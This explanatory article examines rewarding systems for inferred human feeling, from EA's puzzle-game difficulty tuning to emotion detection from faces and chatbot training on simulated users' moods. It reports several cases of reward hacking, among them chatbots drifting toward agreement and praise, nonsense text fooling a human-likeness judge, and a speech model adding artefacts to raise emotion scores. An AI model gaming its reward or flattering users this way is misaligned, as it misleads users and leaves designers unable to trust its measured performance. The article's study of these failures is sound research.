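# Using inferred human feeling as a reward signal, and how it fails

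## What it means to reward a system for how people seem to feel

Rewarding a system for inferred feeling means building software that estimates from outward signs how a person feels, or how satisfied they are, and then acts to raise that estimate. The sign may be a facial expression, a pulse, a click, a heart left under a chatbot's message or a decision to play another round. Game designers have worked on such systems for about two decades. Social media companies rank posts by the reactions they predict, and chatbot developers have begun to train language models on users' reactions. The practice assumes that the estimate, the feeling and the person's considered judgement rise and fall together. When they do not, a system can serve people worse even as its measurements improve.

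A mobile puzzle game from the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) shows the practice in a simple form. The player swaps neighbouring pieces to line up three of a colour, and some starting boards are much easier than others. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* that EA's software uses the player's level and number of attempts to pick the board that maximises the expected total number of rounds that person will play. This is meant to reduce churn, defined here as not playing for seven days. Dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) is the general technique of automatically changing a game's difficulty in response to the player. Xue and colleagues wanted the changes to be invisible, because players who notice that a game has lowered its goal for them feel they have accomplished less.

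EA's trial compared rounds, minutes and revenue, so it doesn't show whether players would agree to this, but other researchers have asked players about automatic balancing in general. *It depends on where AI is used* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed open-ended answers from 310 Chinese players. In about half of the answers on automatic balancing, players welcomed it as a way to suit different players, and in roughly a third because it reduces frustration. Objections were less common: unstable balance (10.3%), lost autonomy (6.5%) and a weaker sense of achievement (1.7%). *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments that most players preferred to set the difficulty themselves, although automatic adjustment had little effect on their overall experience. Some players mind more when they learn of the adjustment afterwards.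 In *Dynamic difficulty adjustment in single-player games*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, 22.6% of achievement-minded players felt that finding out had diminished their achievement. Many players would probably accept a game that eases off to spare them frustration, but players in these studies were not asked whether they would accept one that eases off to delay their quitting.

### Affect, engagement, satisfaction and endorsement

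Discussions of such systems often run together five quantities that need separate names.

| Quantity | What it is | How anyone finds it out |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | What a person feels at a given moment | From the person's own report, or indirectly from behaviour and the body |
| Inferred affect | A system's estimate of the person's feeling or satisfaction | From the output of a model |
| Engagement | How much a person uses a system, in rounds, minutes, messages or return visits | From usage logs |
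| Stated satisfaction | What the person says about the experience when asked | From ratings and surveys |
| Endorsement | What the person approves of on reflection, knowing how the system works and what came of using it | From questions put later, after disclosure |

Researchers usually describe affect along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. Fury and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, so a racing pulse could be a sign of either.

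Suppose someone opens a puzzle game in bed at eleven at night and loses the same level six times, always by a move or two. Her mood sinks, but her engagement rises because she keeps pressing retry. A model that treats retries as a sign of enjoyment raises its estimate as she gets more irritated. Past midnight she gets an easy board and wins. When the game asks for a rating, she gives it five stars, so her stated satisfaction is high after an hour and a half of mostly irritation. The next morning she is tired, and she reads that the publisher deals easy boards to people who look likely to quit. She now wishes she had gone to sleep instead, but no log records this drop in her endorsement. The log can also understate her enjoyment. On Sunday she plays one slow, contented round, with long pauses to talk to a friend, and her log looks like that of a player who has lost interest. A week later she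 deletes the game. She misses it on the train, but a month afterwards she is still glad she deleted it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured some of these gaps on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the site's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts those users followed. They then asked how each tweet made the user feel and whether the user wanted to see others like it. Twitter's own experiments had already found that the ranked timeline keeps people on the site longer. The ranked tweets also left users angrier, sadder, more anxious and happier than the recent ones. Anger rose most, by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), against 0.12 for happiness, so a detector that looked only for happiness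 would have scored the ranked timeline as an improvement. Users wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18.

Economists make a related distinction between revealed preference, which is what a person's choices suggest, and stated preference, which is what the person says. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compares the two in young adults. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would, and they also divided ten coins among the posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none.

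Showing people more of what they say they want may not measurably change how they rate their time. *Compass* (2026) tested a social media feed with built-in moments of reflection. In that feed, 49.3% of what people saw matched what they had said they wanted more of, compared with 20.3% in an ordinary feed. They also gave higher ratings for time well spent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

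Endorsement requires more than coins or ratings do, since it depends on knowing how the system works and how things turned out. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives everyday examples of endorsement conflicting with momentary feeling, such as an athlete who suffers in the gym but is proud of a personal record, or a smoker who enjoys the cigarette but despises the habit.

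### Rewards, proxies and tests

A learning system is built to maximize a number called its reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do. In EA's game, the reward is the number of rounds played, and the policy amounts to a table that sets the difficulty of the next board based on the level and the number of attempts. To fill in the table, the engineers needed to know how likely players are to leave after a win or a loss. Such estimates come from a player model, which predicts a player's skill, behaviour or experience from play data and other signals.

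A count of rounds is a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of what they want. Some proxies are too rare to use directly as a reward. Users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart on roughly one message in a thousand. In such cases, engineers train a reward model to predict how a person would react and use the prediction as the reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with hearts in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, and they state that they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

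Training favours whatever raises the measured reward. Reward hacking means raising it in ways that don't serve the purpose for which someone chose it. If the reward is the number of rounds played, the crudest way to raise it would be to shorten the rounds. Xue and colleagues therefore also checked total minutes, to see whether players were just fitting more rounds into the same time. If the reward is a person's approval, a common form of reward hacking is sycophancy: agreement, praise or validation that the facts don't justify. Neither form requires anyone to intend to deceive.

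Companies usually judge the result by an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a system and compares the results. A second puzzle game shows why the random assignment matters. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) studied a company that offered easier boards to people who had played fewer than twenty rounds in the past week. Comparing those players with everyone else would have meant comparing lapsing players with keen ones. The company therefore chose at random which of some 330,000 eligible players got the easier boards, and left more than half with the usual ones. Over the next month, the players with easier boards played about ten more rounds each than the others, an increase in engagement of roughly 20%, and they also spent more.

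The experiment by Ascarza and colleagues is strong evidence about play and spending, but much weaker evidence about enjoyment. They inferred low enjoyment from a drop in play, then measured success by whether people played more. Someone who cut down because of exams would have counted as a player with declining enjoyment, and then as a success on returning. Random assignment made the comparison between the two groups fair, but nobody measured enjoyment directly.

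### The affective loop

Game researchers usually describe systems that respond to feeling in terms of an affective loop. *Affective Game Computing* (Yannakakis and Melhart, 2023), a survey, divides the loop into four phases. One of its examples is StartleMart, a game for treating post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient walks through a virtual supermarket.

1. **Elicitation.** The game provokes a feeling. The supermarket itself is mildly stressful, and war sounds or flashback scenes add to the stress.
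2. **Sensing.** The equipment records outward signs of the feeling, here the electrical conductance of the patient's skin.
3. **Detection.** A model turns the recording into an estimate of the patient's state, here a level of stress.
4. **Adaptation.** The game uses the estimate to decide what the patient meets next, and the loop starts again.

Each phase can lose information about how the player feels. Sensors are noisy and intrude on play, and few people own them, so most commercial systems rely on logs of what players do. Yannakakis and Melhart warn that such logs show affect only indirectly, because a player who does little may be bored, planning the next move or talking on the phone. Detection depends on labels, which come either from the players themselves or from people watching them, and the two may disagree. The form of the label also matters. The model may output a named state,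 a position on the scales of valence and arousal, or a comparison such as "tenser than a moment ago". Yannakakis and Melhart trust comparisons most and numerical ratings least.

This loop uses optimisation twice. During detection, engineers fit the model to the person by adjusting it until its estimates match the labels. During adaptation, the model stays fixed and the game changes what the person experiences, which moves the person, or at least their visible behaviour, towards a higher estimate. Adaptation can therefore exploit an error that was harmless during detection. If the model mistakes frantic tapping for delight, a policy that produces frantic tapping will earn as much reward as one that produces delight.

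A system can adapt to a player's feelings without maximising anything. Yannakakis and Melhart define the task of adaptation as keeping the player's experience within preset bounds. In Valve's zombie game *Left 4 Dead* (2008), a program called the AI Director varies the number of zombies so that tension follows a curve of peaks and lulls that the designers drew in advance. StartleMart deliberately provokes stress for the patient's benefit. Replacing such a target with "as much as possible" is a separate decision, and most of the failures that concern critics of the practice begin with that decision. EA's system doesn't estimate feeling at all. It uses the probability that a player will quit, and any link between that probability and how the player feels is an assumption outside the mathematics.

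### Why designers want these signals

Behavioural signals are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect. Ascarza and colleagues studied players of a game whose log recorded the result, duration and any purchase for each of 79 million rounds. People tire of surveys, and Milli and colleagues note that working platforms seldom have stated preferences to rank by. Evidence of lasting benefit is even scarcer, because regret or progress towards a goal may take weeks to appear and someone has to follow up to find it. Anderson and colleagues argue that training therefore ends up using whatever signal is dense and available, even where everyone involved would prefer a better one.

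Convenience is one argument for this approach, but its defenders have a stronger one about whose judgement should count. Developers usually train chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators, who compare answers using written guidelines. Han and colleagues object that this treats annotators as stand-ins for users, who often have different aims and values. A heart reaction is crude, but it comes from the person the chatbot was serving.

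Asking people what they want also has faults. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as their most important reason for wanting help with writing. But urgency had almost no correlation with their actual choices, while the effort a task required had a correlation of about 0.6 (where 1 is a perfect match). A designer who relied on their ranking would have prioritized urgency over effort. Milli and colleagues found a different fault when they re-ranked the tweets in each user's timeline by stated preference. The new timeline was less angry and partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents.

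These results are a reason not to treat surveys as conclusive, but they do not show that people endorse their own behaviour. The writing study shows that people misjudge what drives their choices, but not whether they were later glad of those choices.

Anyone who builds or judges such a system therefore has to answer several questions. Which signal should stand for the feeling, and what exactly should the reward count? If a game adjusts its difficulty and people play more rounds, are they enjoying it more? What changes when the system chooses human opponents, so that one player's encouraging win is another's loss? What does a chatbot learn from heart reactions, and how does training on approval produce flattery? When the signal and people's judgement disagree, is the cause the measurement, the optimisation or conflicting wishes within the same person? Would a perfect detector of feeling fix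 the problem, as a reader might hope from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to build machines around recognising human happiness? How would a tester notice that a system had drifted while its measured reward was still rising, and which changes to the objective would correct it? And how much of the answer rests on experiments with real users rather than on argument?

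## Choosing a signal and turning it into a reward

No sensor measures a feeling directly, so a designer has to pick something observable that tends to accompany it. The usual candidates are what people report, what they do, their faces, voices and bodies, and the tone of what they write. The designer must consider how well each signal tracks the feeling and, because it will be used as a reward, how easily a system could change it without improving the feeling.

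| Signal | What it records | When it is available | Common errors | How a system could push it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The person's own judgement | Rarely, since people tire of questions | Poor recall, politeness, different uses of the same scale | Ask only after a win |
| Behaviour | Retries, clicks, time spent, quitting | Constantly, from ordinary logs | Many motives lead to the same action | Make stopping awkward |
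| Face | Movements of the facial muscles | Continuously, given a camera and consent | Polite or frustrated smiles, frowns of concentration | Show jokes and surprises |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness and pace | Whenever the person speaks | Noise, accent, anger that sounds like excitement | Provoke livelier speech |
| Physiology | Mostly arousal, from pulse or sweat | Continuously, given a wearable sensor | Heat, exercise, caffeine | Add loud noises or time pressure |
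| Text sentiment | How pleasant the person's words are | With every message | Sarcasm, or a sad topic mistaken for a bad reply | Flatter, or change the subject |

Behaviour, including churn, is the easiest signal to collect, but its meaning depends on the person and the context. Yannakakis and Melhart warn that a model that infers feelings from gameplay logs may not work for other players or games.

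Bodily sensors detect arousal better than they detect which emotion a person has. Tense events raise activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which speeds the heart and makes the skin sweat, but many different emotions have the same effect. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review, reports that statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments have found no bodily pattern unique to any one emotion. In anger, for example, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same.

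Researchers most often check the other signals against self-report, so its faults carry over to those signals. Some people can't put a feeling into words, and people may also be wrong about what they need. In *Echo-N1*, a report on a companion chatbot, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who says he likes enthusiastic replies but wants calm, practical ones in a stressful period. They therefore infer each user's needs from recent conversation instead of asking. This avoids errors of introspection but removes the user's easiest way to correct the estimate.

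### What faces reveal

Many commercial emotion detectors assume that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. Barrett and colleagues checked this assumption against research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They cite two meta-analyses of spontaneous expressions, the larger of which pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% by emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.32. These results are better than chance, but most of the time people moved their faces in some other way.

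A detector also has to infer the feeling from the face, which is harder than predicting the face from the feeling. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Suppose an office worker is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 25 of them, and that he also scowls in 10% of the other 900. Only 22% of his 115 scowls then come from anger. The 10% is invented because most studies don't report how often an expression appears without its emotion, and a detector's false alarms depend on that figure.

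Smiles have the same problem. Psychologists long took the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 smiled this way in one and 25 of 119 in the other. Whether a fighter was facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did. A system rewarded for such smiles might learn to make people feel watched.

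High accuracy figures for emotion detectors can also mislead. In most studies, the participant, an observer or the scientist judges which emotion was present. Barrett and colleagues therefore say that a match between face and label measures agreement between people, which researchers often wrongly call accuracy. Posed faces make agreement easier because people acting out an emotion come closer to the stereotype than people feeling one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that common training datasets contain only exaggerated or acted expressions, so a detector may do well on them and badly on someone sitting quietly with a phone.

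Later studies have mostly supported the review. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that people in a Tanzanian hunter-gatherer community read emotions from faces in a universal way. The conclusions are still debated, according to *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023).

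Barrett and colleagues say that facial movements do carry information, but that their meaning depends on the person and the situation. A general-purpose model for measuring happiness from faces is therefore hard to defend. A model fitted to one task, with each person's resting face as the baseline, is more likely to work. It may still be illegal in some places, since the European Union restricts emotion recognition in schools and workplaces.

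### Ratings and rankings

Researchers who model players often prefer comparisons to numerical ratings as labels, because people may use the same scale differently. Suppose Ana and Ben each replay two chase scenes and rate the tension from 1 to 10. Ana gives the scenes 3 and 5, and Ben gives them 6 and 8. Both found the later chase tenser. A model fitted to the raw numbers would also learn that the scene Ben rated 6 was tenser than the one Ana rated 5, when Ben may just use higher numbers. Ratings also drift within one person, because by the tenth scene few people remember what they meant by a 6. Judging whether this moment is tenser than the last one relies less on memory.

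A model can learn from such comparisons by giving each scene a score, f, and predicting the chance that a player will call scene A tenser than scene B:

P(A tenser than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(A) − f(B)))

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A's score is 2 higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the players' comparisons.

Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a model trained this way has no fixed zero point. It can learn that the second half of an evening was more pleasant than the first, but not whether either half was pleasant. This is a problem when a designer wants to keep tension below some limit, because the limit has to be set at an absolute level.

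One compromise is to give each player their own scale. *Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of a racing game in which players had traced their own arousal as a continuous line with no upper or lower limit. Because different players' lines covered very different ranges, the researchers rescaled each session separately, so a value of 0.7 means "fairly high for this player in this race". The drawback is that a dull race and a terrifying one can produce similar lines after rescaling.

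### From estimate to reward

If engineers train the predictor itself by reward, reward hacking can begin while they are still fitting it to the labels. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes an emotion recogniser that was rewarded for matching the emotion words people had chosen. Extra words raised the odds of a match and carried almost no penalty, so the model learned to produce long lists of emotions. The researchers then reduced the reward for long answers. Without that change, the recogniser would have scored better but given any system built on it an estimate that was harder to interpret.

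The next decision is how to convert the estimate into a single number. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

r = wV + (1 − w)E

Here V is the person's estimated valence, from −1 to 1, E is engagement, from 0 to 1, and the weight w sets how much valence counts. Goren Gordon and colleagues used a reward of this kind in a robot tutor that they tried with 34 preschool children over two months. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimated both quantities from the child's face, multiplied them by weights fixed in advance and added them up.

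In an invented example, an automated tutor is choosing what to do next with a child learning a second language. It can praise her, tell a joke or give her a harder word. E is the share of the next five minutes for which she is likely to keep working.

| Action | V | E | Reward if w = 0.8 | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.76** | 0.55 | 0.34 |
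| Joke | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| Harder word | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.40 | **0.70** |

The tutor praises the child if w is above about 0.57, gives her a harder word if it is below 0.30, and jokes in between, even though the child and the detector are the same in every column. Small measurement errors also change the tutor's choice. If the detector rates jokes as 0.1 more pleasant than they are, the tutor chooses praise only when w is above 0.67. The formula also has no term for whether she learns the word. The tutor chooses a harder word in the last column because it keeps her busy, so it would also choose a catchy game that kept her busy but taught her nothing.

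Reactions also come late, and the system has to decide what each one was about. TAMER, a framework for training software agents through human approval and disapproval, handles this with a probability curve for reaction times, f(x). If an action took place between a and b seconds before the reaction, its share of the credit is the area under the curve between those times:

credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

Suppose half of all reactions arrive between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds after their cause, 30% in the next quarter-second and 20% in the one after that. If a trainer signals approval with +1, the actions in the corresponding intervals before the signal receive 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This works acceptably for a keypress. Facial reactions are harder to match to events because people also wince before a crash, so Cui and colleagues gave their model data on the face from before and after each event.

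Designers also choose how far ahead the system should look. A learning system usually tries to maximise the next reward plus later ones, each multiplied by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. Li and colleagues set γ to 0, so their agent considered only the immediate reaction. With γ at 0.9, a reaction ten steps further on still counts for about 35% of its value. Looking ahead lets a tutor accept a frown now in return for pride later, but it also lets a system frustrate someone so that it will be rewarded for their relief.

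Finally, the weighted sum treats more of the feeling as always better. A designer who prefers a target, as in *Left 4 Dead*, can reward the system for staying near a value T, for example with r = −(V − T)², or for staying inside a band. If the tutor's only task were to keep valence between 0.5 and 0.7, it would choose the joke, and making the child happier would not increase its reward. A band removes the incentive to push the estimate to extremes, where the detector usually has the fewest training examples, but it doesn't correct a faulty detector. Someone still has to choose the band. A therapist may have clinical grounds for the choice, but an entertainment company has to decide how happy its customers should be.

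### Experiments with faces and arousal, 2018 to 2022

The most direct evidence on whether such rewards can work still comes from older experiments in which software learned from real faces. In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues tried to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures stroke by stroke. It draws each picture from a list of 128 numbers, and changing the numbers changes the picture. In a pilot, seven people viewed 30 sketches while a program scored their expressions through a webcam. People who looked content or amused tended to rate a sketch higher (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55), and people who looked sad or deep in concentration tended to rate it lower (−0.41 and −0.58).

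The researchers then recorded the reactions of 28 people to 334 sketches. They trained one network to predict the reaction from the 128 numbers and another to alter the numbers to improve the predicted reaction. The altered generator drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers. Among 76 new viewers, its sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the original generator's. When 79 people chose between sketches from the two versions, they preferred the altered one in 62% of 4,613 choices. These choices are better evidence than the facial reactions because they didn't depend on the expression detector that had supplied the reward.

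The study also showed that the signal was crude. One viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. Others smiled at their own faces on the webcam, or at the idea of an AI drawing pictures. Viewers' sadness scores rose as they saw more sketches, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session. These errors partly cancelled out across the 28 viewers, but they would have done so much less in a system that adapted to one viewer's face.

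Li and colleagues ran a larger study at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. They recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 and kept data from 498. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes training a character in a version of *Super Mario Bros* by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The researchers studied faces because people press keys often at first and then less often. They told about half of the visitors that their expressions would also train the character, although only the keypresses did. Some visitors could see a leaderboard with the scores of relatives or friends who had come with them.

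A neural network then used two seconds of video around each keypress to classify the press as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 66% for visitors who had neither instructions about faces nor a leaderboard, and 78% for those who had both, compared with about 50% for random guessing. In an offline simulation, the researchers replaced the keypresses with the network's predictions. In the groups where accuracy was 73% or lower, the character learned only slightly better than from random feedback. In the best group it reached a score of around 10, compared with around 20 when the predictions were perfectly accurate. The method therefore worked best where people had a reason to exaggerate their expressions. That weakens the case for faces as an effortless signal, since a deliberate grimace takes effort, much as pressing a key does.

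The same experiment contains a small example of a proxy failing. Scores rose early and then fell, because once the character could run to the right and finish the level, many trainers started teaching it other behaviour, such as collecting mushrooms, which earned no points. The game's score made training look like it was going wrong, when the character may have been learning what the trainers wanted to teach it.

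Cui and colleagues wanted to learn from people who weren't trying to teach. Their 17 participants watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 point for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants knew that their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, but not that their facial expressions would be used for training. The researchers could therefore pair facial expressions with outcomes whose value to the viewer they knew. To see how hard it was to infer those values, six of the researchers watched the faces with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three outcomes. Only one did significantly better than chance.

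A neural network trained on the recordings also beat chance on held-out episodes. In live tests with ten new observers, the taxi used each observer's face to update its beliefs about the three outcomes and adjusted its driving accordingly. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking of the outcomes that leads to the best possible driving. But the participants sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at, so the system never had to distinguish reactions to the taxi from reactions to other things, such as a text message.

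### Learning what someone wants from their face

The taxi and the sketch generator used faces for different purposes. In the sketch experiment, a better expression was the objective. In the taxi experiment, the expression was evidence about an objective that the observer already had. If x is the observed reaction and g is a possible goal, the taxi's reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

P(g | x) ∝ P(x | g) P(g)

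A goal becomes more likely if someone with that goal would probably have reacted this way. The taxi then pursues the most likely goal.

Suppose the taxi could also tell jokes. If its reward were the observer's smiles, it would tell them, and might stop collecting passengers altogether if the jokes made the observer smile enough. If its reward were instead based on an inference that the observer wants passengers collected, jokes would add nothing to it, and the taxi could keep collecting passengers even while the observer looked bored.

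Task learning is therefore the safer use of facial reactions, provided the system interprets them correctly. The network that Cui and colleagues trained received only the observer's face as input, not the taxi's actions. If a joke made the observer laugh just as the taxi hit a parked car, the laugh would count as evidence that the observer likes collisions. Cui and colleagues also warn that someone who knows how such a robot learns could fake reactions to steer it in ways that harm other people around it.

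Jaques and colleagues were more optimistic about making the reaction itself the goal. They suggested that an agent motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against human interests. Their result gives this some support, since people preferred the new sketches. But a chatbot or a game has many more ways than a sketch to make people smile without being liked.

In *Play with Emotion*, Barthet and colleagues trained software to drive the racing game so that its race would follow the emotional course of a human player's. They selected the sessions of 27 expert drivers from 108 recorded sessions and averaged their arousal lines to make a target, t. Every quarter-second, the program found the five most similar moments in the human recordings and took a weighted average of their arousal as its estimate, h. Its reward was (1 − |h − t|)², which is highest when the two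 match and falls steeply as they diverge. Another version gave +1 when h lay within the statistical margin of error around t and −1 when it didn't.

The trained drivers reproduced the arousal lines accurately, and using arousal to decide which game situations to explore next also made them better at racing. Because the program imitated recorded feelings, it could not manipulate anyone, and the experiment gives no evidence about what a live player would feel. Its equations are still a useful model for designing a reward that follows a planned emotional course instead of always rising.

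### Rewarding language and voice models since 2025

More recent work uses language models instead of cameras, and simulated people instead of real ones. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort a simulated user. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user with a given personality, situation, goal and hidden intention. After each reply, it reasoned about how this character would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The chatbot's reward was the final score divided by 100. A conversation lasted at most ten turns and ended early if the score reached zero.

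On a test of emotional support, the chatbot's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended at the top of the scale rose from 2% to 42%. Its score on a mathematics test barely changed, from 77.8 to 76.6. Without an instruction to write out its reasoning before each reply, the chatbot reached only 61.7 on the emotional support test, and models trained that way tended to settle on stock reassurances.

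These are large gains, but the same simulator supplied both the training reward and the test score. "Verifiable" in the paper's title means that a reader can inspect the reasoning steps that lead to the score. Nobody checked the score against the feelings of a person in the conversation. Wang and colleagues also tested the finished chatbot on a stricter simulated user who accepted fewer of its approaches, and its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. That was still far above its starting score on the ordinary test, so the chatbot had learned more than the quirks of one character, but about a quarter of its score depended on how easy the character was to please.

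Praise and what the researchers call deep empathy became much more common in the chatbot's replies, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues regard this as a move from shallow problem-solving to real empathy, and people in distress often do want to be heard before being advised. But their category of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user's view, and a reward based on mood at the end of ten turns cannot distinguish a user the chatbot has helped from one it has soothed into a bad decision. As evidence against reward hacking, the researchers point out that higher scores didn't come from longer replies. This rules out padding, but the chatbot could still have raised its scores by agreeing too readily, which doesn't require longer replies.

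Zhang and colleagues object to letting one simulated user both hold the conversation and score it. In their own tests of Echo-N1, the simulated user isn't given the scoring criteria, and a separate model does the scoring. But the separation is incomplete, because the scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote and graded many of the sample replies used to train the reward models. A bias specific to Gemini could therefore pass into the chatbot during training and then raise its test scores.

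Echo-N1's training added two rewards together. One reward model compared each reply with a reference answer to judge which showed more empathy, rather than rating the reply on its own. The other judged whether the reply sounded human. The researchers first used general-purpose language models for this second judgment, which led to severe reward hacking. The reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange sentences that the judge accepted as human. On a test of telling human from machine writing, Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude were right only 42% to 51% of the time.

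They then trained their own judges. A judge that saw only the reply was right 90.8% of the time on the ordinary test and 90.6% on a set of the strange sentences from the earlier failure. A judge that also saw the preceding conversation was right 89.5% of the time on the ordinary test but only 31.3% on the strange sentences. These figures favored the reply-only judge, but only the judge that also saw the conversation was usable. When the researchers trained the chatbot against the reply-only judge, severe reward hacking returned, and the chatbot learned to produce natural-sounding replies that made no sense as answers.

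The empathy judge had a similar weakness. It picked the better reply 93.3% of the time on familiar material but 69.0% of the time when the replies came from a different language model. Training pushes a chatbot towards replies that its judge hasn't seen, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how the judge performs as a reward. When the judge itself was rewarded only for its final verdict, its reward levelled off and its results on fresh examples got worse. Scoring the quality of its reasoning as well kept the improvement steady.

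In *RRPO*, a study from Alibaba, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a speech generator to produce speech that a reward model scored as more emotional. The generator learned to raise its score by adding acoustic artefacts, which made the speech sound worse to people. The researchers retrained the reward model to give such shortcuts less reward, and listeners then rated the speech as more expressive and more natural than that of the earlier versions.

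## Tuning game difficulty to keep people playing

A level that bores an expert can defeat a beginner, so any fixed difficulty suits only some players. Early adaptive games tried to avoid both boring and frustrating players. EA's 2017 system instead tried to maximise the number of rounds a person plays before leaving. EA published the equations, so anyone can work out when such a system would make a game easier or harder.

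### Keeping players between boredom and frustration

The older systems are based on flow, a state of absorbed and enjoyable concentration that the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described in 1975. Designers draw it as a channel on a chart of skill against challenge. Above the channel the game is too hard and the player grows anxious, and below it the player grows bored. A program can try to keep the player in the channel by comparing their performance with a target and changing the game to close the gap. Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga (2020) describe a simple version in *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames*. The program divides the player's performance by the performance expected at that point, and leaves the difficulty unchanged while the result is between 0.8 and 1.2. The game is too hard if the result is lower and too easy if it is higher.

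Hunicke and Chapman, in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, tried to act before the player failed. Their system of 2004, Hamlet, ran inside the shooting game *Half-Life* and looked for "flailing", in which a player keeps drifting towards a point where she lacks the health or ammunition to go on. Hamlet tracks the damage she takes and treats the total over the next t moments as a bell curve with mean tμ and standard deviation σ√t. If she has z points of health, the chance that she runs out is

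P(shortfall) = 1 − Φ((z − tμ) / (σ√t))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Take a player who loses 3 points a second on average, with a standard deviation of 6 (the numbers are invented). Her chance of running out within ten seconds is about 21% if she starts with 45 points and 60% if she starts with 25. In the second case Hamlet might leave a health pack nearby or weaken enemies that have not yet appeared.

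Hunicke and Chapman proposed two policies. A "comfort zone" would keep players at around half health. A "discomfort zone", for experienced players, would keep them at 15% or 20% most of the time. The designer therefore decided how much stress a player should feel, and the software, Hamlet, was meant to produce it. Hunicke and Chapman planned to test Hamlet with heart-rate monitors and to call it a success if players stayed equally aroused while surviving longer.

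Research since then has not settled whether such systems improve play. *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design* (Guo, Thawonmas and Ren) found mixed results across the literature and criticised the field for relying too heavily on flow theory. The narrower idea that people like moderate difficulty has better support. *Leveling up fun* analysed almost 1.8 million player votes on levels from a puzzle game, a racing game and a platform game. Players preferred intermediate difficulty in all three, and also preferred levels about as hard as they had expected.

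Enjoyment was only one possible aim. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026), a review of training games, points out that these systems were designed for engagement, flow and satisfaction rather than lasting competence. A trainee could spend an afternoon in the flow channel and be no better at the job the next week.

### From rescuing players to maximising rounds

Xue and colleagues instead criticized existing systems for easing a player's current difficulty without accounting for how easy the game should be over the long run. Their method plans the difficulty of the whole game at once.

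It describes a player's position by two numbers, the level k and the trial t, meaning the number of the current attempt at that level. Let w be the chance of winning the round. Let c_W be the share of players who leave after a win at that position, and c_L the share who leave after a loss. Each round then has three possible results:

- The player wins and goes on to the first trial of the next level, with probability w(1 − c_W).
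- The player loses and tries again, with probability (1 − w)(1 − c_L).
- The player leaves, with probability w·c_W + (1 − w)·c_L.

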